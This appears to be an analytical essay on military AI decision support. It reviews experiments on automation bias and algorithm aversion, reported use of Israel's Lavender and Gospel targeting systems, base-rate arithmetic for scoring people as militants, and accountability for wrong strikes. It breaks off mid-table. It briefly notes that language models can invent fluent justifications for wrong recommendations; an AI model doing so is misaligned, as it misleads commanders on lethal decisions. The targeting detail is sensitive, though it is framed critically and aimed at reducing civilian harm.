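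Greater accuracy can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A person who checks for months and finds nothing wrong has little reason to keep checking. Suppose 10 percent of a model's forecasts contain a serious data error and the staff catch 80 percent of them, so 2 faulty forecasts in every 100 reach the commander. The developers then reduce the error rate to 2 percent, but the staff become careless and catch only 10 percent of the faulty forecasts. The commander still receives 1.8 faulty forecasts in every 100, almost as many as before, although the model makes a fifth as many errors.

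### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst," and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but they decided at random whether the advice was right, so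 it was wrong about half the time under either description.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one feature, so participants could not check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
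| Adjusted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of rates for wrong advice differ mainly in their denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors amount to roughly 8 percent. For the public, 143 errors in about 796 such trials is 18 percent. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice that accounts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. Their 95 percent ranges are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. The adjusted rates are more useful to a reviewer, who wants to know how often people follow wrong advice.

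Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. But the figure of about 45 percent for aversion probably doesn't measure it well. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. They had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in most of those trials their first answer was probably already right and the advice agreed with it.

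If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice, and accepted the advice in 29 of those, or about half. They would have given up a right answer for wrong advice about 10 percent of the time. By this rough estimate, cadets were still more likely to resist good advice than to accept bad advice, but the gap is smaller than the published counts suggest.

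The comparison between the groups has a similar weakness. The public identified only 52 percent of the aircraft correctly in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, so following it was a smaller lapse for the public than for the cadets. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

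It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy. A vendor's claim that its model has been extensively tested could sway a brigade staff just as much, so the staff should ask to see the test results.

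### From identifying aircraft to forecasting attacks

A cadet who doubted the AI's advice in an easy round could compare the picture with the guide again, but a commander can't check a forecast against attacks that haven't happened yet. He can check the reports behind the forecast, though these may be wrong or incomplete in the same places. People may therefore rely on an attack forecast more than the cadets relied on the AI, which could be reasonable if they have little else to go on.

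*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) offers some support for this. Horowitz and Kahn ran the same aircraft task in 2022 with about 9,000 adults, including the 702 in the West Point comparison. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both poorer pictures and less time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of uncertainty and haste.

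The adviser in these experiments also differed greatly from a forecasting model in daily use. It was right only half the time, and participants saw it for only a few minutes. They had not seen the months of good performance that can make users careless. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that automation bias would be more common with a reliable system, so the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent may underestimate the bias in a staff that has used a good model for a year.

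The difference in dates could also affect the comparison in the other direction. By 2025, the cadets had probably had far more chances to use AI tools and see them make mistakes than the public had in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task had not changed and that most people would still have limited knowledge of AI. That is plausible, but a new public sample would be stronger evidence.

Unlike commanders, cadets have not led a brigade, and a wrong answer in a 12-minute survey did not endanger anyone. Experience might help a commander notice that a forecast makes no sense, or it might make him too sure of his own hunches.

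For attack warnings, the experiment's most serious gap is that it did not test errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the system gave no alert. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so this error could not occur. In the earlier example of 400 districts, three of the week's 12 attacks took place in the 372 districts that had no warning. The West Point results don't show whether a staff would have noticed other signs of trouble there.

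Horowitz and Kahn also studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it, using a single score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

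This result measures how much people relied on the advice, but not how much of that reliance was a mistake, because it counts changes to right and wrong answers alike. The 16 percent is also uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 overall, when the highest score was 0.86. Still, if the pattern is real, a one-hour introduction to a forecasting tool could make officers rely on it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

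### Experiments with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger military study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, found the opposite of automation bias. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets in two experiments. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

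In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

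The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they trust the machine too little, because approving fewer strikes on the software's advice is a mistake only if that advice deserved as much trust as the officers'. People could also approve too many strikes on advice from either source and still appear averse to the software. The abstract reports that the extra detail led to more thoughtful evaluation, but a commander would want to know whether it increased approval of good recommendations more than of bad ones.

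In an Australian experiment, trainee officers largely ignored labels like those produced by image-recognition software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 short video clips each. In every clip a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels, such as a named box around a rifle or camera, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees chose correctly. In one set of clips, the object the stranger was carrying had a large effect on their choices.

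Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves. They add that the study's instructions warned that labels might be wrong, which may have led some trainees to disregard all of them. With so few participants, the estimates are consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment with more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems that differ in several features at once. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary of research on service members, reported that they questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power.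 Officers who express such caution in a survey might behave differently when a forecast flags an area during an operation.

None of these studies tested a forecast used to decide where to send troops. People may be unusually careful when deciding whether to shoot or bomb, because a mistake can kill someone immediately. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow the software when the expected harm to civilians was greatest. A commander who is only sending a patrol to a valley may be much less inclined to question the forecast, so these results could understate how readily a headquarters would follow one.

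### How a headquarters adds to the error

Participants in these experiments saw the advice directly and decided alone. In a headquarters, a forecast passes through several people first. The valley's 30 percent became a red square at the brigade's briefing, and that evening the brigade may report to its division that it expects an attack there. The division would then expect an attack that the model forecast as only 30 percent likely, because each person, without lying, had shortened the message for a busier reader.

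The division may then count the same evidence twice. If its own software uses the brigade's incident log, it will probably also estimate the valley's risk at about 30 percent, and an officer may take this as confirmation. In a district where the average weekly risk is 7 percent, two independent forecasts of 30 percent would together justify an estimate of about 71 percent. Since both forecasts come from the same reports, the right figure is still 30 percent. The division can avoid this mistake if every forecast lists the data behind it.

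Staff may also leave out the forecast's uncertainty because they think a commander wants a clear answer. A commander who asks "Will they attack or not?" makes it hard for a captain to reply "30 percent." The commander will probably get more honest estimates by asking what would raise or lower the number.

Orders can produce over-reliance even if nobody has automation bias. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification of friendly aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favored the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this problem from an individual operator's bias, because senior officers who order their staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants are responsible for the over-reliance. The distinction also matters when a court or inquiry decides who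 is responsible for the harm.

A brigade order might require a platoon in every sector with a forecast above 20 percent, unless the commander signs an exception. Under this rule, an officer has to explain himself only when he overrides the forecast, and he will look reckless if a bomb then goes off. If he follows a bad forecast, he has obeyed the order. He may therefore follow the forecast even when he is fairly sure it is wrong. Dobos and colleagues describe a related idea, moral buffering, in which people rely on a machine because sharing the decision with it makes the blame easier to bear. A fairer rule would require a short written reason for following the forecast as well as for overriding it, and for leaving a sector without troops when other evidence points to danger.

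Under time pressure, people are less likely to notice errors. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check the reports behind one sector's forecast, twelve sectors take two hours. If the software updates every hour, she can check at most half of them before the next map arrives. Some reports claimed that people had only seconds to approve targets from Israel's Lavender system, which would make checking even harder, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. CSET warns that software that seems easy to use can lead organizations to rush decisions or assign too few people to them. A headquarters that cuts its intelligence staff because the model is fast may lose the person who would have found the duplicate report.

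Loss of skill is harder to demonstrate. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling," the concern that soldiers who leave difficult judgments to machines will lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not test this, and a study of an hour or less can't show how a skill declines over years. But judgment usually improves through practice with feedback, and an analyst who only passes on the model's figures gets no practice at estimating risk. She may be unable to tell when the model has gone wrong, or to estimate risk herself if the network fails. The brigade could have her make the forecasts without the model one week in every eight and track her accuracy over time.

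### Remedies and the evidence for them

Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designers can best reduce automation bias by making users examine the output critically and verify it independently. An analyst can do this by writing down her own estimate for each sector before she sees the model's. If she writes 10 percent for the valley and the model gives 30, she knows where to look for a duplicate report or a missing tip. If she sees the model's estimate first, she may just look for reasons to agree with it.

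The experiments can't show how much answering first helps, because every participant in the aircraft task gave an answer before receiving advice. The cadets' 8.3 percent therefore applies to people who had this protection, and the rate could be higher in a headquarters that starts with the model's map. Committing to an answer may also make people more stubborn, which would increase algorithm aversion, so the analyst's estimate should prompt a discussion rather than automatically replace the model's.

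Recording both estimates also lets the brigade check later which was more accurate. Suppose that on 40 occasions the analyst estimated a 10 percent chance of attack and the model estimated 30 percent. About 12 attacks should have followed if the model was right, and about 4 if the analyst was. If the brigade chooses the model after eight or more attacks and the analyst after seven or fewer, it has about a 5 percent chance of choosing wrongly. As in any test of the forecast, the brigade should use weeks in which it did not change its patrols.

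Displaying ranges could help convey the analyst's uncertainty to the commander. Instead of a red square, the map could show "30 percent, plausibly 15 to 45," followed by how often attacks came after earlier forecasts of about 30 percent. Sectors with too few patrols to support an estimate could be gray instead of green, which might prevent some errors of omission. These changes would cost very little, but none of these experiments compared a range with a single figure or a color, so the effect of ranges on commanders is uncertain.

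Adding an explanation carries more risk. Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. CSET adds that large language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A fluent paragraph about why the valley is dangerous may persuade a commander even if the model that wrote it played no part in producing the forecast. A list of the actual incident reports would be less pleasant to read, but the analyst could check it.

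Somewhat more evidence supports training, though it is indirect. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, possibly because of their training. In the Australian experiment, trainees who had heard that labels could be wrong seem to have ignored the correct ones too, which suggests that a general warning is not enough. Officers probably need to learn which forecasts are likely to fail, such as those for sectors with few patrols, places with no recent attacks, or the weeks after insurgents change their methods.

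An exercise with planted errors can test whether officers recognize faulty forecasts. Suppose 5 of the 20 forecasts given to trainees contain faults, such as a duplicate report or a missing week of data. An officer who rejects everything will catch all five but also reject 15 sound forecasts, so the examiner should score both kinds of error. Some of the faults should make a dangerous sector look safe, to test whether officers miss threats that the forecast fails to show. CSET recommends official qualifications, with examinations, for people who use these systems in lethal operations, and regular certification for their units. An officer who finds 8 of 10 planted errors in one examination could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so the unit should combine results from many exercises.

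A named challenger is an officer whose job at each briefing is to argue against the forecast. In the invented brigade, this would have put the analyst's note on the agenda instead of leaving it in her folder. The challenger should question the squares forecast as lowest risk as well as those forecast as highest risk, or the role won't help catch threats the forecast misses. The role may also become a ritual in which the same officer raises the same objections every morning. Rotating the job would help, as would recording each objection and whether later events supported it.

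The experiments provide no direct evidence for this remedy, because their participants worked alone. Kahn and colleagues suggest using team experiments to study procedures that call for too much trust in a system, and similar experiments could test whether a challenger helps. CSET proposes a responsible AI officer in each unit, who would share information about the system's limits and keep a record of its faults and its users' mistakes. That record would help the challenger, but one person should probably not do both jobs if the AI officer is also expected to persuade the unit to use the software.

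## Scores that mark people and buildings for attack

A score for a person is harder to check than a forecast for an area, and a mistake can lead an army to kill a shopkeeper at home with his family. Even the label that the score predicts is open to dispute.

Observers are more likely to disagree about who counts as a "member of an armed group" than about whether a bomb went off. An insurgent movement may include gunmen, couriers, judges, tax collectors and farmers who shelter the gunmen out of fear. Hamas governed Gaza for years, so many people with ordinary public jobs worked for it. Fortune (2024), relaying an Israeli investigation that it had not verified, reports that the training data for Lavender, an Israeli scoring system, included civil defense workers. If developers label such workers as militants, the model will give high scores to people who resemble them, and a test that uses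 the same labels will count those scores as correct.

### Learning from a few confirmed members

An army usually has a short list of confirmed members of an armed group and knows little about everyone else. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a method for such cases called positive-unlabeled learning. The software looks for characteristics that confirmed members share, then searches the rest of the population for people who have them. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool of this kind "for finding new terrorists." Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology.

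In a hypothetical case, an army has confirmed 500 of 10,000 fighters, or 5 percent. Among people who often change phones, 2 percent are confirmed fighters. If the army was equally likely to have confirmed any fighter, that group has 20 times as many fighters as confirmed fighters, so 40 percent of its members are fighters.

But armies don't find fighters at random. If this army closely watches people who change phones, it may have confirmed 20 percent of the fighters among them, in which case only 10 percent of the group are fighters. The software would overstate the risk by a factor of four, and nothing in its data would reveal the error. Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork." That criticism is fair to an army that can't check the method's assumptions, but too harsh on the method itself, which can work when they hold. Keeping the files of people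 whom analysts investigated and cleared would help, because those people are the army's best examples of civilians.

A trait can also stop being useful for identifying militants. Changing addresses often could raise a person's Lavender score, according to The Washington Post. In October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. After that, moving house could no longer distinguish a militant from his neighbors. It is unclear whether the developers adjusted the scores.

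### A rare trait in a large population

Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes 10,000 fighters. A test finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. More than half of the people it flags are civilians, even though it classifies about 99 percent of the population correctly.

The army can change the mix by moving the cutoff, the score above which it marks a person. The first and last rows of the table use invented error rates for a stricter and a looser cutoff.

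| Cutoff | Fighters found | Others flagged | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Loose | 95% | 3% | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |

Moving from the middle cutoff to the loose one adds 500 fighters and 19,800 civilians to the list, or about 40 civilians for each additional fighter. An officer who needs more names by tomorrow can get them by loosening the cutoff, without changing the model.

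The share of civilians on the list also rises if fighters are rarer than the army thinks. With 1,000 fighters instead of 10,000, the middle cutoff marks 900 fighters and 9,990 civilians, so 92 percent of the people on the list are civilians.

### How good the checking has to be

A list that is half civilians may still help analysts decide whose files to read first. Before using it for anything more, someone would have to remove nearly all the civilians using other evidence. If that check confirms 90 percent of the 9,000 fighters, it must clear about 96 percent of the 9,900 civilians for the remaining list to be 95 percent fighters. For the list to be 99 percent fighters, the check must clear more than 99 percent of the civilians, and about 80 of them would still be on it. Even then, the law on attacks requires a judgment about each person, whatever the list's overall accuracy.

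Independent sources can help a great deal. In the next table, each human source confirms 95 percent of the marked fighters and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the marked civilians.

| Check | Fighters left | Civilians left | Fighters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| One source | 8,550 | 990 | 90% |
| Two independent sources | about 8,120 | 99 | 99% |
| Two sources repeating the same rumor | 8,550 | 990 | 90% |

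Dropping one of two independent sources leaves ten times as many civilians on the list. An analyst who only rereads the phone records that produced the score adds no independent evidence, because a civilian's records that look suspicious to the software will probably look suspicious to her too.

Checking only that a marked person is male improves the list very little. If all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly marked civilians are women, the check raises the fighters' share of the list from 48 to 65 percent. If the software has already marked mostly men, the check hardly changes the list.

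### The first account of Lavender

On April 3, 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham. His main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Nadibaidze and colleagues summarize it, the system used surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants to score each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said that at its peak it had generated 37,000 potential human targets, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

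The investigation also reported that staff checked samples of the list by hand for the first two weeks of the war, then stopped once a sample was found to be 90 percent accurate. After that, officers could adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, according to the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Officers knew that about 10 percent of the markings were errors and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to militants or none.

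If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list at its peak, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. The system would then have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the Gaza residents who were not militants, compared with one in 100 in the invented test. Such a low rate is possible, but it raises the question of how the staff measured it. If they used the same intelligence files as the software, they showed only that their judgments matched its output. A loose definition of "operative" would also have made the list look more accurate. If a sixth of the people whom staff confirmed as operatives had no military role, only 75 percent of the list were militants, and the number of wrongly marked people rises from 3,700 to 9,250. The 90 percent figure also describes only one sample, and the list probably became less accurate if officers later lowered the cutoff.

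### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian, with which Abraham had shared his findings. It denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated on October 19, 2026, maintains that position and says that neither Lavender nor Gospel, the companion tool for buildings, may be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the statement, a trained analyst has to examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer has to approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

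Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, because rating people by their suspected association with militants is a way of predicting who is a militant. The denial could still be accurate if the tool in the presentation was a separate system that the military did not use in this war, but the statement contains no such explanation.

The rest of the statement mostly describes rules, while the officers described what people did. The two accounts could both be true, because an army can forbid reliance on a score while some of its units rely on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), as Nadibaidze and colleagues summarize it, reconciles them in a similar way. Its author thinks Lavender's designers intended it to store intelligence on persons of interest, and that the military may then have used it to validate targets.

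### The later reporting

The most detailed later account is the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. These sources confirmed that Lavender gave people a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group. They said analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel.

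Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect." They argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders accepted. The longer review times show that 20 seconds was not the general practice, but the investigation also contains evidence that some reviews were minimal. According to The Washington Post, the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Another person said that at times the only check required was that the target was male.

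These accounts are compatible if practice varied between units and weeks, or if the 20 seconds covered a final approval after someone else had vetted the target. The experiments on over-reliance can't settle the matter, because none put participants under comparable pressure. One officer told the Guardian that superiors shouted at staff to bring them more targets.

Sources on both sides also had reasons to present events in a certain way. Israel was facing genocide charges at the International Court of Justice, while some former commanders who spoke to The Washington Post were critical of Unit 8200's focus on AI. Soldiers who described illegal or careless conduct by their own side had less to gain, but they spoke anonymously and could describe only what they saw.

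No outsider has established how many of the people on the list the military attacked, how many of those attacks relied mainly on the score, or how many of the dead were militants. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defense research institute, concludes that the available evidence points to a focus on speed more than accuracy. That fits most of the testimony, but it is a judgment about the military's purpose and doesn't give an error rate.

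### Marking buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical targets. According to The Washington Post, it combines the output of hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. An analyst reviews Gospel's suggestions, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the military's list of targets.

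Finding a buried launcher is a detection task, and a second source can often confirm the result. But if the only reason to attack a house is that a suspected militant lives there, the case for attacking it depends on his score being right. Human Rights Watch lists the family homes of suspected militants among the types of target that media reports attribute to Gospel. It also confirmed that the military had a tool that works like the one the press calls "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular location, often his family's home.

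Suppose the score is right about 90 percent of the people it marks as militants, the address is current for 85 percent, and the phone's owner is at home for 80 percent of alerts. If these errors are independent, only 61 percent of strikes would hit a house with a militant inside, though his family could be there in every strike.

Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel was introduced, and that the system generated 100 a day. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets there by mid-December 2023 and that its military said it was using AI to select many of them. These figures do not measure accuracy, and the military has not published how many of the system's suggestions were wrong.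 A system judged by its daily output could improve its results by suggesting weaker targets.

### The choices that people make

People chose the cutoff, the amount of checking and the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Any of these choices can affect more lives than an improvement to the model.

The time available for checking depends on staffing. The Washington Post describes a target center with about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, reviewing 37,000 people would take 77 days at five hours per person, 19 hours at three minutes, and two hours at 20 seconds. An army that wants the whole list reviewed within a week therefore cannot review each person thoroughly, even if its written procedures require it.

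The reported limits on civilian deaths also rose. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organization that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in this war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The officers in the first investigation put it at 15 or 20 for a low-level member and as many as 100 for a commander, according to Nordot. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not set such limits by category.

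Strikes under a limit of 15 may kill fewer bystanders than that, but even a modest average can add more civilian deaths than the model's errors. If 1,000 strikes killed every intended target and an average of five civilian bystanders per strike, and 10 percent of the targets were also civilians, 5,100 civilians would die. A perfect model would let the army cancel the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 of them. The army would save 4,000 if it kept the flawed model but chose times and weapons that reduced the average to one bystander per strike.

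Commanders also need to know how many civilians are in a building, and a simple rule for estimating this can do more harm than a sophisticated model can prevent. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit estimated occupancy for a campaign against about 50 buildings by counting phones near a cell tower and dividing by the number of people who normally lived in the district. A building at 25 percent or less showed green and could be referred to a commander. If two of ten equally large buildings in a district are full and the rest are empty, the district's occupancy is 20 percent, so all ten show green, including the two full ones. The soldier said the count also missed children without phones and people whose batteries had died.

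Senior commanders could not easily correct for any of this because, according to former officials, the reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. The officials also said an internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. A commander who knew that a recommendation depended on slang in an intercepted call could have asked an Arabic speaker to listen to it, but Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists.

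### Earlier campaigns against individuals

Armies made lists of suspected insurgents long before they had machine learning. In the Phoenix Program, which began in the late 1960s, the United States and South Vietnam used informants and interrogations to identify members of the Viet Cong's political organization, whom they tried to capture, kill or persuade to defect. Officials set quotas for these results, which gave districts a reason to count doubtful cases. An informant with a grudge could put a neighbor on the list. Today, similarly weak evidence, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect, can raise a person's score, and software can apply it to everyone in a territory at once.

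American forces later organized such operations as a cycle of six steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location* (Al Nahyan, 2019) describes how each operation produces intelligence for the next. Soldiers identify a man, locate him, and capture or kill him. Analysts then study what the soldiers found, such as his phone, and pass on new names.

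The cycle can spread a mistake. If the first man was innocent and his phone holds 50 contacts, those people now count as associates of a suspected insurgent, and their scores may rise. The army may notice the mistake if it captures and questions him, but an air strike would kill the person best able to explain the evidence.

Skynet, an American program that Nadibaidze and colleagues list, analyzed patterns in data to identify couriers who carried messages for terrorist organizations. Couriers are even rarer than fighters. In a hypothetical country with 50 million phone users and 500 couriers, a system that found every courier and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other users would list about 5,000 innocent people, ten for every courier. Analysts might use such a list to decide whom to investigate. A courier may also be more useful to an army alive, because he can lead it to the people he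 works for.

Researchers also disagree about whether killing an insurgent group's leaders helps to defeat it. Al Nahyan cites some research that finds it counterproductive and other research that finds it makes groups more likely to collapse. A perfectly accurate score would not resolve this disagreement, because it would identify the leaders without predicting the effects of killing them.

### Detention on the basis of a score

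Armies and police can also use a score to decide whom to detain. Leaked Chinese documents from 2017 describe a police data platform in Xinjiang that flagged large numbers of people as suspicious. The authorities then sent many of them to detention camps. China presented the campaign as counterterrorism, but it treated much of ordinary religious and social life as suspicious. A more accurate platform would only have found more people who fit this overly broad definition.

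A government can release a person it wrongly detained, so the error is less final than a killing, but it is still serious. If the army in the invented population detained everyone on its list for six months, the 9,900 civilians would lose a combined 4,950 years of freedom. Attacks would probably fall because 9,000 fighters would also be in custody. Officials might take this as proof that the scores were right, but it would not show whether any particular detainee was a fighter.

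An army can test its scores if it detains people instead of killing them. A review board can hear each case without seeing the score, with a lawyer for the detainee and evidence from outside the database. If the board releases the same share of people with scores of 90 as with scores of 60, the score does not distinguish members from others in that range. The army should run this test on a small number of people it has other grounds to hold, since detaining thousands to test a model would be a serious wrong.

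### Whether the tools reduce harm to civilians

The IDF says its tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of errors, and there is a reasonable case for this. Tired analysts overlook things, and a database can show within seconds that a suspect moved out last month or that the house next door is now a shelter. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which accepts that faster and broader analysis may help people make decisions that comply with the law. If the army would carry out the same strikes anyway, better information about who is in each building should save lives.

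This argument is weak because it assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. An army that carried out 100 strikes without the tool, killing an average of four civilians in each, would kill 400 civilians. If the tool halved that average but supplied enough targets for 1,000 strikes, the army would kill 2,000. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, argues that finding the enemy faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. That could offset the increase, but only if the additional strikes do shorten the war. Mimran, who supports the military use of AI, said that it transformed the pace of targeting but not the quality.

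Al Nahyan expects AI to reduce harm to bystanders because machines don't tire. But fatigue is only one cause of error, and a system that doesn't tire can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. His paper doesn't test whether AI reduces harm overall.

The total number of deaths in Gaza can't show how AI affected civilian deaths. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted 45,000 deaths by the end of 2024, more than half of them women and children, but it does not separate civilians from combatants, and the IDF disputes its data. Israel also reportedly relaxed its limits on civilian deaths while expanding its use of AI, so a comparison with earlier wars couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

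A useful test would need a record of each strike that includes the score and cutoff, the other evidence, the time spent on review, the number of civilians the staff expected to kill and the number who died. Investigators would need to establish the identities of the dead without seeing the scores. They could then compare strikes that began with a software suggestion to similar strikes that began with an analyst's own work, under the same limit on civilian deaths. They would need about 430 resolved cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of mistaken identifications from 10 to 5 percent.

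The investigators should also examine a random sample of people whom the software marked but the army did not attack. Otherwise, they would learn how well the whole process worked but not how many civilians the software had marked before somebody checked its results.

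## Who answers for a decision shaped by a forecast

When investigators establish that a strike killed the wrong person, they still have to work out who should answer for it. They face the same task when insurgents attack a town that an army left unguarded because the forecast risk was low. In both cases several people usually contributed to the decision, but the law regulates attacks much more closely than failures to protect.

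### A wrong strike and an unguarded town

In the invented district, software gives a phone repairman a score of 92 out of 100 for how likely he is to belong to the insurgent group. He tests repaired phones by using them to call his own, so his number appears in the call records of nine known fighters. An analyst with four minutes per file marks him "confirmed." The commander orders a strike on the repair shop, which kills the repairman and two customers.

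| The strike | Knew | Controlled | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model had learned from confirmed fighters, without files on people whom analysts had cleared | Training data and manual | A plain warning about people who have many contacts for innocent reasons |
| Tester | The test used labels from analysts who had already seen the scores | Approval of the software | A test on independently checked cases |
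| Analyst | An old police file gave the man's trade | The word "confirmed" | A note of the doubt |
| Commander | The slide said "confirmed, two sources" | The order, its timing and the weapon | A question about the sources, both of which were phone records |
| State | It had halved the time for each file | Staffing and rules | Enough analysts to check the files, and compensation for mistakes |

Two weeks later, the model forecasts a 4 percent chance of attack on a market town in a rarely patrolled western sector. The mayor has asked for guards, but the commander sends his only spare platoon to the valley, where the forecast is 30 percent. On Friday insurgents attack the market and kill 14 people.

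| The town | Knew | Controlled | Owed |
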